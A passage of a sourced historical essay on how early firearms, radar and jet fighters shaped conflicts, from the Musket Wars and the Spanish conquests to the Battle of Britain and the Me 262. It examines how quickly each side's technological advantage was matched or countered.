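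Morocco's victory at Tondibi, on the Niger, looks even more impressive, because the Moroccans were outnumbered ten to one. The square law would require each Moroccan to be 100 times as effective as his opponent, so most of the larger army probably never fought, as at Halidon Hill. Chroniclers describe the Songhai driving a herd of cattle at the Moroccan line, and the gunfire turning it back on them. Songhai had also just been through a civil war. The Moroccans took Gao and Timbuktu and destroyed the Songhai empire, but Songhai princes held out for years in the wetter country to the south, where the invaders suffered heavy losses from disease and ambush. Within about thirty years the sultan had stopped sending governors across the Sahara, and the descendants of his soldiers ruled Timbuktu independently.

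### The Musket Wars

Māori fought hand to hand, with clubs and staffs of wood, stone and bone, until European ships began bringing muskets around 1800. Most ships called at the Bay of Islands in the far north, home of the Ngāpuhi tribe. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) says the tribe had a near monopoly in the early arms trade.

Ngāpuhi's first muskets did not help them. In about 1807, the neighbouring Ngāti Whātua tribe ambushed a Ngāpuhi force with a few muskets at Moremonui and, according to *Hongi Hika* (Ballara, 1990), took advantage of the time the muskets took to reload. Two of Hongi Hika's brothers died there, and Hongi, who later led Ngāpuhi, survived by hiding in a swamp. Later campaigns convinced him that muskets would work if he had enough of them.

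Getting enough muskets took more than ten years. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley 1997) gives the best figures. One early expedition of 800 men carried 35 muskets. Visitors in 1820 estimated that there were 500 around the Bay of Islands, and estimates for 1821 range from 1,000 to 2,000. About 300 of these came with Hongi, who had visited England and traded most of the presents he received for guns in Sydney on his way home (NZHistory, *Hongi Hika*).

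A handful of muskets could be enough to win against people who had never seen one. Bentley quotes a warrior who went on a raid to the south in 1819 with four guns. When defenders climbed the towers of their fort to throw stones and pull faces, three marksmen shot them down. The others took the noise and smoke for the work of a god and stopped resisting. This advantage took almost no time to field, but it could last only until the enemy learned what a gun was.

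In 1821, near present-day Auckland, Hongi's Ngāpuhi attacked Ngāti Pāoa, who had traded with ships since the 1790s and had about 100 muskets of their own. Ngāti Pāoa charged out of their fort and drove Hongi's men back. Hongi recovered by forming a tight wedge of warriors. His musketeers stepped out of it to fire and withdrew into it when the enemy charged, much as European gunners sheltered among pikemen. The muskets were mostly cheap exports from Birmingham workshops, and Ngāpuhi had to shoot the Ngāti Pāoa chief four times to kill him. Ngāpuhi nevertheless stormed two forts, and beat the Waikato tribes the next year. In 1823 they hauled canoes overland for twelve days to attack an island in Lake Rotorua.

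Hongi took revenge for Moremonui in 1825. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says that 500 Ngāpuhi with muskets beat more than 1,000 Ngāti Whātua at Te Ika-a-ranganui. Under the square law, the Ngāpuhi would have needed to be only four times as effective as their opponents, which is believable even with bad muskets. Some accounts say 1,000 Ngāti Whātua died, which is less believable, since Ballara notes that Hongi himself put the number at 100.

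For a time, groups with a lead in muskets could use it to get more. Custom required men to grow kūmara, the local sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow the white potatoes that Europeans had introduced. Raiders took captives, who grew potatoes and prepared flax to trade for more muskets, which were used in more raids. NZHistory puts the number of captives at about 2,000 in 1818 and about another 2,000 in 1821. Bentley finds that a musket at the Bay of Islands in the 1820s usually cost about ten large pigs or 120 baskets of potatoes.

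Ngāpuhi could not stop the same traders from selling to everyone else, and flax grew along coasts that Ngāpuhi did not control. In the early 1830s, a ton of cleaned flax bought two muskets. Sydney merchants shipped 5,888 muskets to New Zealand in 1831 alone, not counting the last weeks of December or the guns that whalers brought. Hepburn-Roper counts more than 18,000 over the whole decade, for a population that NZHistory puts at perhaps 100,000. In 1832, during the siege of a fort at Tauranga, different traders supplied the two sides. At another siege that year, in Taranaki, the defenders let some of the besiegers into the fort to sell them surplus muskets.

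By 1830–32, several of Ngāpuhi's main rivals had a gun for every warrior and had redesigned their forts. Keane's *Musket wars* describes an outer fence that slowed attackers within close range of the defenders, who fired from a trench behind a second fence. In 1828 Ngāti Pāoa, whom Hongi had crushed seven years earlier, helped defeat a Ngāpuhi war party. Other tribes beat Ngāpuhi expeditions in 1831 and 1832.

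Ngāpuhi thus had muskets for about eleven years before they made much difference. They then had the upper hand for seven to ten years, depending on whether one counts from the raids of 1818 or the much larger ones of 1821. That was long enough for any single campaign, but Hongi, as Ballara points out, did not try to occupy the land of the people he defeated, and little that he won outlasted the lead. Ngāti Toa, who had lost their home on the west coast, did better. Under their chief Te Rauparaha, they moved south, seized Kāpiti Island and its trade, and then attacked South Island tribes until those tribes had muskets too. A colonial court later fixed tribal boundaries as they had stood in 1840, so groups that had taken land and held it until then had a legal claim to it.

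Historians disagree about how much of this the musket caused. In later work summarised in NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, Ballara argues that the wars arose from custom and old grievances and would have happened without guns, though with less destruction. Ballara and the historian James Belich both think potatoes contributed more to the killing than muskets did, because they fed armies far from home. According to the publisher's description of Wright's *Trading Blows* (2026), muskets were not numerous until the wars were well under way.

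These arguments explain well why the wars happened and how far they spread, but less well why Ngāpuhi won in 1821 and lost in 1828, since they had potatoes in both years. The spread of muskets fits that timing, but so does Hongi's death in March 1828. Keane notes that no one could raise such large forces after he died. Muskets probably decided the battles of 1821–25. The later defeats had at least two causes, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

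### Mexico and Peru

Guns contributed less to the conquistadors' success than some writers on AI suggest when they treat it as a precedent for a small, better-equipped group taking over a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few small cannon. Only 13 of the soldiers had arquebuses, and 32 had crossbows. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica, or Aztecs, drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and he lost hundreds of men and his artillery. A week later, at Otumba, the survivors beat a much larger army with swords, lances and a couple of dozen horses.

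Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. Of these, 62 were mounted and perhaps a dozen had guns. Atahualpa came into the walled square with several thousand attendants, few of them armed for battle. The Spaniards ambushed them, captured him and killed a great many people without losing a soldier. Cannon and horses added to the panic, but the Spaniards did most of the killing with swords.

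The historian John Guilmartin argued that steel and cavalry gave the Spaniards in Peru an overwhelming tactical advantage. Matthew Restall gives more weight to disease and Indigenous allies than to steel. The siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521 supports Restall's view. Fewer than 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Mexica rule, and smallpox had already killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and much of the city's population. But the Spaniards also had thirteen small warships with cannon, which their allies lacked, and these helped cut off the island city. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed Atahualpa's father, and the succession war that followed left many Andean peoples willing to help Pizarro.

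In *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, Hoffman (2011) calls the advantage in the Americas biological, not military, but also observes that Chinese or Japanese invaders would have carried the same diseases. Disease therefore can't explain why the conquerors were European. It also killed the Spaniards' allies as readily as their enemies.

Spaniards with the same equipment failed elsewhere. Expeditions to Florida in the 1520s ended in disaster. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had no capital to seize or emperor to capture, learned to fight on horseback, killed two Spanish governors, and by 1604 had destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. Steel and horses let a few hundred men survive battles that would otherwise have killed them, and made them worth allying with. That advantage was probably necessary for the conquests, but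 it probably would not have brought down either empire without local allies and epidemics.

The technological gap narrowed slowly. By 1537 Inca fighters were riding captured horses and using a few captured guns, but the Spaniards could bring more of both by sea. The last independent Inca state fell in 1572.

### Hoffman's tournament

By 1800 Europeans had conquered about 35 percent of the world's land. China had guns first, but Hoffman's explanation gives more weight to the fact that Europeans kept making them better and cheaper.

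Hoffman measures this with prices. A gun can become cheaper because iron becomes cheaper or because gunsmiths become more productive, and the following equation separates the two:

ln(p/w₀) = a − bt + s₁ ln(w₁/w₀) + … + sₙ ln(wₙ/w₀)

Here p is the price of the gun, w₀ is the wage of skilled workers, and w₁ to wₙ are the prices of the other inputs, such as iron, copper and capital. Each s is an input's share of the cost, a is a constant, t is the year, and b is yearly productivity growth. The method assumes competition among many small producers, since otherwise a fall in price caused by a monopoly's collapse could be mistaken for productivity growth.

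Productivity in making French artillery grew about 0.6 percent a year between 1463 and 1785. The rate was 1.4 percent for English artillery between 1382 and 1439, but only 0.1 percent for French muskets. Before the industrial revolution, the usual long-run rate was 0.1 percent or less. Over the 322 years of the French artillery series, the same labour and materials would end up producing about 1.4 times as much at 0.1 percent growth, and nearly seven times as much at 0.6 percent. Growth was fastest in the earliest years. In Frankfurt, productivity in making handguns rose 3 percent a year between 1399 and 1431, as metalworkers learned how little copper they could use without the gun blowing up.

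Guns also improved, which most of these figures leave out. In about 1600, French infantry fired 0.2 successful shots per man per minute, counting pikemen, and by 1750 they fired 2. The flintlock, which replaced the burning match with a spark, accounts for about an eighth of that tenfold gain. The rest came from additions such as the ramrod, the paper cartridge and the bayonet. The bayonet let armies give every pikeman a gun.

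Hoffman attributes the improvement to a tournament. European rulers fought almost constantly for glory and territory, and rulers of major states risked little personally if they lost. They could raise heavy taxes at a tolerable political cost. After each war the losers copied the winner, and the next round started from a higher level. Hoffman's later book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) puts this into mathematics. Two rulers compete for a prize P. They buy amounts of military effort z₁ and z₂, at costs of c₁ and c₂ per unit, and each wins with a probability equal to his share of the total. The first ruler chooses z₁ to maximise

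P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − k

where k is the fixed cost of going to war at all. If both rulers do this, their total effort is

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

If two rulers compete for a prize of 100 and each has a unit cost of 1, their total effort is 50. If taxes are twice as hard to raise in both countries, total effort falls to 25, and weapons improve more slowly because armies learn by fighting and buying. Weapons also improve more slowly when the rulers are unevenly matched. If one ruler's unit cost is 1 and the other's is 3, the weaker ruler's expected gain before the fixed cost is 6.25, compared with 25 in an even match at unit costs of 1. He is then much more likely not to fight, in which case the contest stops. Hoffman thinks this happened in Japan after the Tokugawa shoguns unified it, and in China under strong dynasties. China's main enemies were also steppe horsemen, against whom early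 guns were of little use, so its gunsmiths learned less even from frequent war.

The evidence for Europe is much better than the evidence for the comparison with Asia. Hoffman has no productivity series for Asia and only two Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630. Relative to the price of food, these were three to nine times as high as English and French prices. He relies more on the fact that gunfounders and officers went from Europe to Asia to sell their skills, and hardly ever the other way. The Ottomans, who had been so far ahead at Chaldiran, were hiring such experts too. After the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571, Venetian founders judged captured Ottoman cannon fit only for melting down, although the historian Gábor Ágoston thinks the gap remained small until the late seventeenth century. Hoffman also accepts that cheaper guns can't explain the conquests without better taxation,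 training and supply.

Crude firearms were slow to change warfare in India. By one estimate, about 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries were already there in 1565, and they and other Europeans sold weapons and taught tactics. These had little effect at first, because Indian armies relied on fast cavalry that early guns could rarely stop. European methods began to dominate Indian battlefields only in the late eighteenth century, when European officers brought lighter field guns and two more centuries of practice.

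## What did early radar decide?

Radar, which detects distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them, became useful much faster than guns did. Britain went from a first demonstration to a national air defence in less than five years. On 26 February 1935, in a field near Daventry, the government radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt and his assistant Arnold Wilkins picked up a BBC transmission reflected off a bomber overhead. By September 1939, Britain had 21 coastal radar stations, known as Chain Home.

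Germany also had working radar by then, and its sets were better in most respects, so Britain had hardly any head start. But Britain had more sets, and its air force had spent several years learning how to use the information.

### How the sets worked

A radar transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves, and a receiver times the echo. The pulse travels at the speed of light, c, and has to go out and back, so an echo that arrives after a time t comes from a distance of

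d = ct/2

An aircraft 150 kilometres away returns an echo after a thousandth of a second. A Chain Home pulse lasted 20 millionths of a second, so the echoes of two aircraft overlapped if their distances from the radar differed by less than about 3 kilometres. *The Chain Home radar system* (Neale, 1985) explains that operators could briefly shorten the pulse to separate the echoes, and that experienced operators estimated the size of a formation from the way its combined echo flickered.

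Direction was harder to measure. The width of a radio beam in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial. Chain Home's wavelength was 10 to 15 metres, so a beam 10 degrees wide would have needed an aerial 70 to 105 metres across, too large to turn to follow an aircraft. Fixed aerials on steel towers 110 metres high sent radio waves across an arc of about 100 degrees. The operator found an aircraft's bearing by comparing the strength of its echo on two receiving aerials set at right angles. Comparing the echo's strength on aerials at different heights gave the aircraft's angle above the horizon, and so its altitude.

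Germany's two main sets used shorter wavelengths and aerials that crews could turn. The table draws on Neale, Bournemouth University's *Radar Recollections* and, for Würzburg's accuracy, NSARC's *German WW2 Radar* (2009), a radio club's slides.

| | Chain Home | Freya | Würzburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 10–15 m | 2.5 m | 53 cm |
| Range | About 160 km | 90–150 km | 29–35 km |
| Typical error | 1 km in distance, up to 12° in bearing | Larger than Würzburg's | 25 m in distance, 2° in bearing |
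| Altitude | Yes, roughly | No | Yes |
| Aerial | Fixed towers | Turned towards the target | 3 m dish, folded for transport |

At a range of 100 kilometres, a bearing error of 12 degrees misplaces an aircraft by about 21 kilometres. Chain Home also could not detect low-flying aircraft, or follow any aircraft inland. In July 1939 the Royal Air Force (RAF) began adding a separate set, Chain Home Low, to cover low altitudes. Chain Home's main technical advantage was that a single station could give distance, bearing and altitude at long range.

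Watson-Watt deliberately built Chain Home from crude, existing radio technology. The International Churchill Society (2022) quotes his slogan, "Give them the third best to go on with", because the second best comes too late and the best never comes. The first five stations entered service in the late summer of 1938, about 42 months after Daventry and nearly two years before Britain needed them. Radar with a much shorter wavelength depended on a device that British physicists first ran in February 1940, and it could not have been ready in numbers by the summer of 1940. Gregory Clark, an American officer, later called Chain Home's technology a dead end. He was right, and by 1942 the RAF had handed many of its duties to better sets, but by then Chain Home had done its main job. Germany had built better radar but had only about eight Freya sets when the war began.

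### From a radar echo to an interception

In the RAF's exercises of 1934, 70 percent of the bombers reached their targets unhindered, even though the umpires had told the defenders where and when to expect them. The defenders had too little time. According to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*, fighters at readiness needed at least seven minutes to take off and another ten to climb. In those 17 minutes, a German Heinkel 111 cruising at 214 miles per hour would cover about 60 miles, farther than London is from the Sussex coast. Detecting it 100 miles out to sea would give the defenders up to 28 more minutes.

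In the summer of 1936, two years before the first radar stations were ready, the RAF began trials at Biggin Hill, south of London, to find out how it could use radar's warning of a raid. Henry Tizard, the chemist who chaired the government's air defence committee, had pressed for the trials. Controllers assumed that radar would give them about 15 minutes' notice, and practised directing fighters towards bombers using position reports like those a radar station would send.

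Tizard gave controllers a simple rule for directing fighters to bombers. The controller drew a line between the two groups, measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course, and sent the fighters off at the same angle on their side of the line. The two courses and the line formed a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed would reach its tip together, and faster fighters would get there early. If the bombers turned, the controller drew a new triangle. Interceptions improved steadily. The main remaining difficulties were knowing where the RAF's own fighters were and getting them to the right height.

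A test with real radar at Bawdsey, on the Suffolk coast, went badly in 1937. While the controllers were still trying to direct their fighters, Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, could hear the bombers passing overhead. The radar was working, but it produced too many reports, which often contradicted each other. According to *Radar Personalities*, a group at Bawdsey worked with the RAF that year to develop a "filter room", where staff compared and sorted out the raw reports before anyone acted on them.

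The network built around this room became known as the Dowding system. In *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991), the aviation writer Derek Wood follows a typical raid through it. Radar operators on the coast saw the raid forming up over France and telephoned its distance, bearing and height to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, Bentley Priory. Several stations usually reported the same aircraft in different places. *RAF ground radar early warning* describes how an officer called the filterer resolved these differences. Since the stations measured distance much better than bearing, he drew an arc around each station at the distance it had reported and took the point where the arcs crossed as the aircraft's position.

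Each raid got a number, and the filter room passed its track to the operations room at Bentley Priory, the regional group headquarters and the sectors below them. Once the raid crossed the coast, the Observer Corps, which had some 30,000 members, followed it by eye and ear. The group decided which sectors should send up squadrons. A sector controller, who could handle at most six squadrons, then steered the fighters by radio. He knew where they were because their radios regularly sent out a tone on which ground stations took bearings. The squadron leader took command when he saw the enemy, and the controller guided the survivors home after the fight.

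Estimates of how much this improved interception differ. By one common estimate, 30 to 50 percent of fighter sorties found the enemy under the older methods and about 90 percent did during the Battle of Britain, so radar and the control system together made a given number of fighters two or three times as useful. British operational researchers, scientists who studied how the forces used their equipment, passed down a much larger estimate. In their account, radar multiplied the chance of an interception by ten, and their own work on reporting and control doubled it again. Because the chance can't exceed 100 percent, a twentyfold increase requires a starting point of 5 percent or less. The rate may have been that low for pilots searching without help, but not with the system of ground observers that Britain already had. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, although it doesn't separate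 radar's effect from that of the control system.

Doubling effectiveness through better organisation would still be worth as much as doubling the number of fighters in the air. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) says that the German armed forces had no equivalent of Britain's operational researchers. Britain's real advantage was in adoption capacity, Michael Horowitz's term for the money and organisational change that a military innovation requires.

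### Did radar decide the Battle of Britain?

From July to October 1940 the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to win control of the air over southern England, which both sides considered necessary for an invasion. It failed, and Germany postponed the invasion indefinitely.

The best argument for radar is that without it, Fighter Command would have had to keep patrols in the air all day. A fighter could stay up for about an hour and a half, and August has about 15 hours of daylight, so keeping one squadron in the air from dawn to dusk takes ten flights. If each squadron can make three or four flights a day, it takes about three squadrons to keep one on patrol. The group defending the south-east had about 20 squadrons, so perhaps seven would have been airborne at any moment, spread along the coast, and a large raid would have met one or two of them. With radar, squadrons could wait on the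 ground until a controller knew where to send them.

*Clipping the Eagle's Wings* (Gray, 2012) attributes the German defeat in the Battle of Britain mainly to a failure of strategy, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Horst Boog, a German historian, writes in Probert and Cox that the Luftwaffe had lost 40 percent of its aircraft in the western campaign, and that its commander, Hermann Göring, did not meet his senior officers to discuss air superiority until 21 July. Germany's best fighter, the Messerschmitt 109, could spend only about 20 minutes over south-east England. British factories were building about 400 modern fighters a month, and an invasion fleet would also have had to get past the Royal Navy. Adolf Galland, a leading German fighter pilot, said after the war that British radar and fighter control had been "a very bitter surprise", but he had taken part in the defeat, and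 good British equipment was a less embarrassing explanation for it than bad German planning.

Some of these German failures came partly from misunderstanding radar. The Luftwaffe bombed several stations between 12 and 18 August and put Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight, out of action for longer than any other. At Poling, the RAF had a mobile set working in nearby woods within about a day and a half. German listeners heard the new signals and thought the chain was intact. Göring stopped the attacks. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* attributes this to his failure to grasp how much British defence depended on radar. Paul Deichmann, a German staff officer, argued for leaving the stations alone because they would bring British fighters up to be shot down.

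Staff officers studying the Battle of Britain have found it hard to reproduce the British victory. Christopher Foxley-Norris, who flew in the battle, later wrote a staff college exercise about it. He worked through the usual factors and concluded that the Germans had to win, and his superior told him to fudge the result.

*Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain* (Fagan, Horwood and colleagues, 2020) is a more systematic attempt to measure how close the battle was. To make an imaginary campaign, a computer picks a day of the real battle at random, records its losses, returns it to the pool and picks again until the campaign is complete. To test a different German plan, it picks some kinds of day more often than others. Each scenario used 10,000 such campaigns.

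Fagan and colleagues measured Fighter Command's strength in pilots, who were scarcer than aircraft:

strength after t days = 1,259 + (0.85 × 11 × t) − pilots lost

Here 1,259 is the number of pilots on 6 July and 11 is the average number who joined each day. Each newcomer counts as 0.85 of a pilot because novices were more likely to be lost. Germany "wins" if strength stays below a threshold for ten days around the time when Germany would have to decide whether to invade. That time depended on the tides.

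Nobody knows what that threshold was, so Fagan and colleagues calculated it from the beliefs of three hypothetical historians. The historians put Britain's chance of winning the real battle at 50, 84 and 97.7 percent, which implies thresholds of 1,437.5, 1,383 and 1,328.5 pilots, respectively. The table shows the chance of a British victory each historian should then accept if the Germans had acted differently.

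| Change in German conduct | Historian who began at 50% | At 84% | At 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch to bombing London in September | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Campaign starts three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Both of these | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| More raids on airfields, none on London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Early start, more raids on airfields, none on London | Almost 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

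Starting three weeks earlier helps Germany more than sparing London, partly because Fighter Command would have begun with about 165 fewer pilots. But Fagan and colleagues doubt that Germany could have started then, since the Luftwaffe was still fighting in France for most of June. The method also assumes that the British would not have responded to a better German plan. Oddly, all three thresholds are higher than the 1,259 pilots Fighter Command had at the start, so in this model it can lose the battle with more pilots than it began with. The table is therefore better evidence that German choices mattered than of how close Britain came to defeat.

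The study does not test radar, because British radar was working throughout the battle and every imaginary campaign is a reshuffling of days with radar. Counting pilots would also be a poor test. Without radar, fewer British fighters would have found the enemy, so fewer pilots might have died in the air, while more bombers would have reached the airfields and factories.

Radar and the control system together probably decided the air battle, since it is hard to see how Fighter Command could have kept meeting large raids with half or a third as many fighters. The 1937 test suggests that radar without the control system might well not have been enough. Whether the system also saved Britain from conquest is much less certain, because even after a German victory in the air, an invasion would still have had to get past the navy. The advantage was also limited to daylight. When the Luftwaffe turned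 to bombing at night, controllers could bring a fighter within a few miles of a bomber, but the pilot could see only a few hundred yards. Britain had no good defence against night bombing until early 1941, when it had enough night fighters with their own radar and better ground radar to guide them.

### Radar without a system

A good radar set could do little by itself, as Germany learned early in the war. On 18 December 1939, a Freya radar on the North Sea coast detected British bombers more than 100 kilometres away. Its commander telephoned a fighter unit, which suggested that he was plotting seagulls. The fighters took off late but still shot down 12 of the 22 bombers, which were flying without escort in a clear sky.

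By 1941 the United States Army had mobile radar in Hawaii. Just after seven in the morning on 7 December, two privates at the Opana station, on the northern tip of Oahu, picked up a very large formation about 130 miles to the north. Their shift was supposed to have ended by then. They telephoned the information centre, where most of the staff had gone to breakfast. The officer still there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was new to the job and knew that American bombers were due from California. He told them not to worry. The formation was Japanese, and its aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor about 50 minutes after the radar first detected them.

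Fifty minutes was more warning than Fighter Command usually got. The centre had no reliable way to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and nobody on duty had the authority and experience to order fighters up. With the warning, crews could have manned their guns and closed watertight doors, and some fighters could have taken off, though the battleships would still have been attacked.

At Savo Island, in the Solomons, American radar failed against an enemy that had none. On the night of 8–9 August 1942, two destroyers with search radar guarded the approaches to an Allied landing force. Seven Japanese cruisers and a destroyer steamed between them. Japanese lookouts, trained for night fighting and using large binoculars, saw one of the American destroyers from more than five miles away. Neither destroyer noticed the Japanese. Echoes from the islands cluttered the radar screens, and Allied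 commanders had counted on a detection range that the sets could not achieve so close to land. Aircraft had sighted the Japanese the previous morning, but their reports arrived late and described the force wrongly. The Japanese sank four heavy cruisers and killed more than 1,000 sailors.

In November 1942 the US Pacific Fleet told its ships to set up a space where one team would combine radar and other reports into a single picture for the captain. The following August, at Vella Gulf, six American destroyers used radar to ambush four Japanese destroyers at night and sank three without loss. The American ships also had newer radar and better tactics, so the new arrangement was not the only reason they won.

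### How quickly each side caught up

From 1942 the two sides introduced new radio and radar devices so often that we can measure how long each took to respond to the other. Dates of first use vary by a few weeks between accounts, so these response times are approximate.

| Device | First use | Copy or countermeasure | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| British radar and searchlights on aircraft hunting U-boats | June 1942 | Metox warning receiver, August–September 1942 | 2–3 |
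| Gee, a British radio navigation aid for bombers | March 1942 | German jamming, August 1942 | 5 |
| British 10 cm radar on ships | Spring 1941 | Naxos warning receiver, autumn 1943 | About 30 |
| British 10 cm radar on aircraft hunting U-boats | March 1943 | Naxos warning receiver, autumn 1943 | 6–7 |
| H2S, British ground-mapping radar | January 1943 | Naxos, autumn 1943; German copy in service, spring 1945 | 8; about 26 |
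| Window, British foil strips | July 1943 | New tactics within weeks; new German night-fighter radar in wide use by early 1944 | Under 1; about 6 |

Britain's centimetric radars, which worked at a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, all depended on the cavity magnetron. This is a copper block in which streams of electrons set up powerful radio waves as they pass a ring of small cavities, much as blowing across a bottle produces a note. John Randall and Harry Boot ran the first British one at Birmingham University in February 1940. Engineers at the company GEC then improved it, and a British mission took it to the United States that autumn (Grant, 2024). At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an aerial only 70 centimetres across can make a beam 10 degrees wide, so a precise radar could fit in an aircraft. Engineers in the Soviet Union and Japan had built similar devices before the war, but neither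 country put them into service on nearly the same scale.

German submarines, or U-boats, had to surface to recharge their batteries, usually at night. In June 1942 British aircraft began finding them with radar that used a wavelength of about 1.7 metres, and lighting them up with a searchlight for the last part of the attack. Within three months Germany was fitting U-boats with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar's signal and gave the crew time to dive. Metox could not pick up the newer centimetric radar that British aircraft began using in March 1943. Germany lost 41 U-boats in May, and on 24 May Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes.

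This is one of the few cases where the outcome clearly came before the countermeasure. The U-boats withdrew about three months after the new airborne radar entered service, while Naxos, the German receiver that could detect it, arrived after six or seven. But radar was only one cause of the withdrawal. In the same months the Allies also had more long-range aircraft and escort ships, and were reading much of the U-boats' radio traffic. That summer the Germans wasted time on a wrong explanation. A captured British airman told them that aircraft were homing in on faint radiation from Metox, their older radar receiver, and Dönitz ordered his crews to switch it off.

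Germany took so long to respond to centimetric radar on ships because it did not know that such radar existed until it examined a downed British bomber. RAF commanders had argued over whether to fly H2S, a radar that showed coastlines and cities on a screen, over Germany. Its magnetron was very hard to destroy in a crash, and the navy's allies in Coastal Command wanted to keep it secret for the U-boat war. The bomber commanders won the argument, and H2S first flew on the night of 30 January 1943. Three nights later a bomber carrying it came down near Rotterdam, giving German engineers a magnetron about a month before Coastal Command's aircraft began using theirs.

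The Germans could not copy the captured set quickly. They needed more than two years to get their own centimetric radar into night fighters, and then only into a few. Naxos, a warning receiver, was much easier to build because it only had to detect the signal. It took about eight months from the capture, but the first models were fragile and gave U-boats little warning.

Window, which was simpler still, consisted of foil strips cut to half the wavelength of the radar they were meant to confuse, so that they reflected its signal strongly. By 1943 German night fighters relied on a control system in which one Würzburg radar followed a bomber and another followed the fighter hunting it. Strips about 27 centimetres long filled the Würzburg's screen with false echoes. The British had known since early 1942 that this would work, but they held it back for more than a year because they feared the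 Luftwaffe would use it against them. German engineers had independently developed the same thing, and Göring had forbidden further work on it for the same reason.

Bomber Command first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent in earlier raids on the city. Three nights later another raid started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. Within weeks the Luftwaffe was sending fighters to hunt by eye over the burning cities and broadcasting the bombers' general position to any fighter in the area. It then brought in SN-2, a night-fighter radar with a wavelength of more than three metres, which the existing Window strips barely affected. On 30 March 1944 the RAF lost 95 of 795 bombers on a raid to Nuremberg, though bright moonlight and a long, straight route also helped the defenders. That July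 a German crew mistakenly landed a fighter carrying SN-2 in England, and within weeks the RAF was dropping longer strips.

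## Why did the first jet fighters change so little?

In July 1944 Germany and Britain both sent jet fighters into service. The German Messerschmitt 262 was about 100 miles per hour faster than the best American fighter, and German factories built well over a thousand of them. On the German jets' most successful day, they shot down 16 of the more than a thousand Allied aircraft over Germany.

### A fast aircraft with a short-lived engine

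By 1944 propeller fighters were close to their maximum possible speed. The power an aircraft needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so flying at 540 miles per hour instead of 440 takes about 85 percent more power. Propellers also lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound.

A turbojet pushes an aircraft forward with a jet of hot gas instead of a propeller. A compressor squeezes the incoming air, and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas spins a turbine, which drives the compressor, and then rushes out of the back of the engine. The engine becomes more efficient at high speed because the aircraft's motion helps to compress the air (Budrass 2018, *The hun is not always ahead of us in secret weapons*).

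The Me 262 had two Junkers Jumo 004 engines. The final version of the engine produced 1,980 pounds of thrust, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*. An engine's useful power is its thrust multiplied by the aircraft's speed, so if both engines sustained that thrust at 515 miles per hour, the jet's top speed near the ground, they delivered about 5,400 horsepower. That is around three times the output of a P-51 Mustang's engine. *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (Bradsher, 2014) gives a top speed of 540 miles per hour at 20,000 feet. The fighter version also carried four 30-millimetre cannon, which could wreck a heavy bomber with a few hits.

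The engine's hot parts wore out quickly. Turbine blades spin fast in burning gas, and they slowly stretch unless the metal resists heat well. Good heat-resistant steel needs nickel and chromium, and the Allied blockade had left Germany short of both. According to Budrass, the British alloy was about half nickel, while one German substitute was 30 percent nickel and a later one contained none. Junkers made the combustion chambers from mild steel with a baked-on aluminium coating, and the chambers buckled. Price, in *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, says that early engines rarely ran for more than ten hours, and that the version Junkers put into mass production in June 1944 had a nominal life of 25 hours.

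The engine also responded slowly to the throttle. A pilot who opened the throttle roughly could put the flame out or set the engine on fire. Once he had throttled back to land, he usually had to complete the landing, because the engines might not regain thrust in time for a second attempt.

The Jumo 004 at least took little labour to build, about 700 hours compared with 3,000 for a piston engine, according to Russell's review of *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a 2016 book by the historian Hermione Giffard. Giffard sees the jet as a substitute for powerful piston engines that Germany lacked the resources to make or improve. In *What is technical success?* (2018), Giffard adds that officials knowingly gave up reliability and even safety to get engines quickly, and that slave labourers built many of them in the Harz mountains. Budrass replies that the Luftwaffe wanted the jet for its speed,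 and gave up scarce fuel and factory output to get it. Adolf Galland, the commander of German fighters, said in April 1944 that he would rather have one Me 262 than five of the older Messerschmitt 109s, which supports Budrass on this point.

Budrass also argues that an engine that lasted 25 hours was less absurd than it sounds. In 1942 a Focke-Wulf 190 fighter on the western front lasted only 25 flying hours on average before it was lost or damaged beyond repair. An Me 262 used up two engines in that time, which together took 1,400 hours of work to build, or 56 for each hour flown. A piston engine that took 3,000 hours to build required 30 hours of work per flying hour if it ran for 100 hours, but 120 if it was lost with its aircraft after 25. The comparison is rough, since Giffard had to use figures for bomber engines, and BMW eventually built some of its piston engines in 1,250 hours, at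 which point the jet had no advantage in labour.

Squadrons could tolerate short-lived engines only if they could replace them. Budrass says there were more than enough spares. Walther Hagenah, an Me 262 pilot whom Price interviewed, remembered too few and blamed a chaotic transport system that often failed to deliver supplies. Both could be right, since spare engines may have been built but not reached the squadrons.

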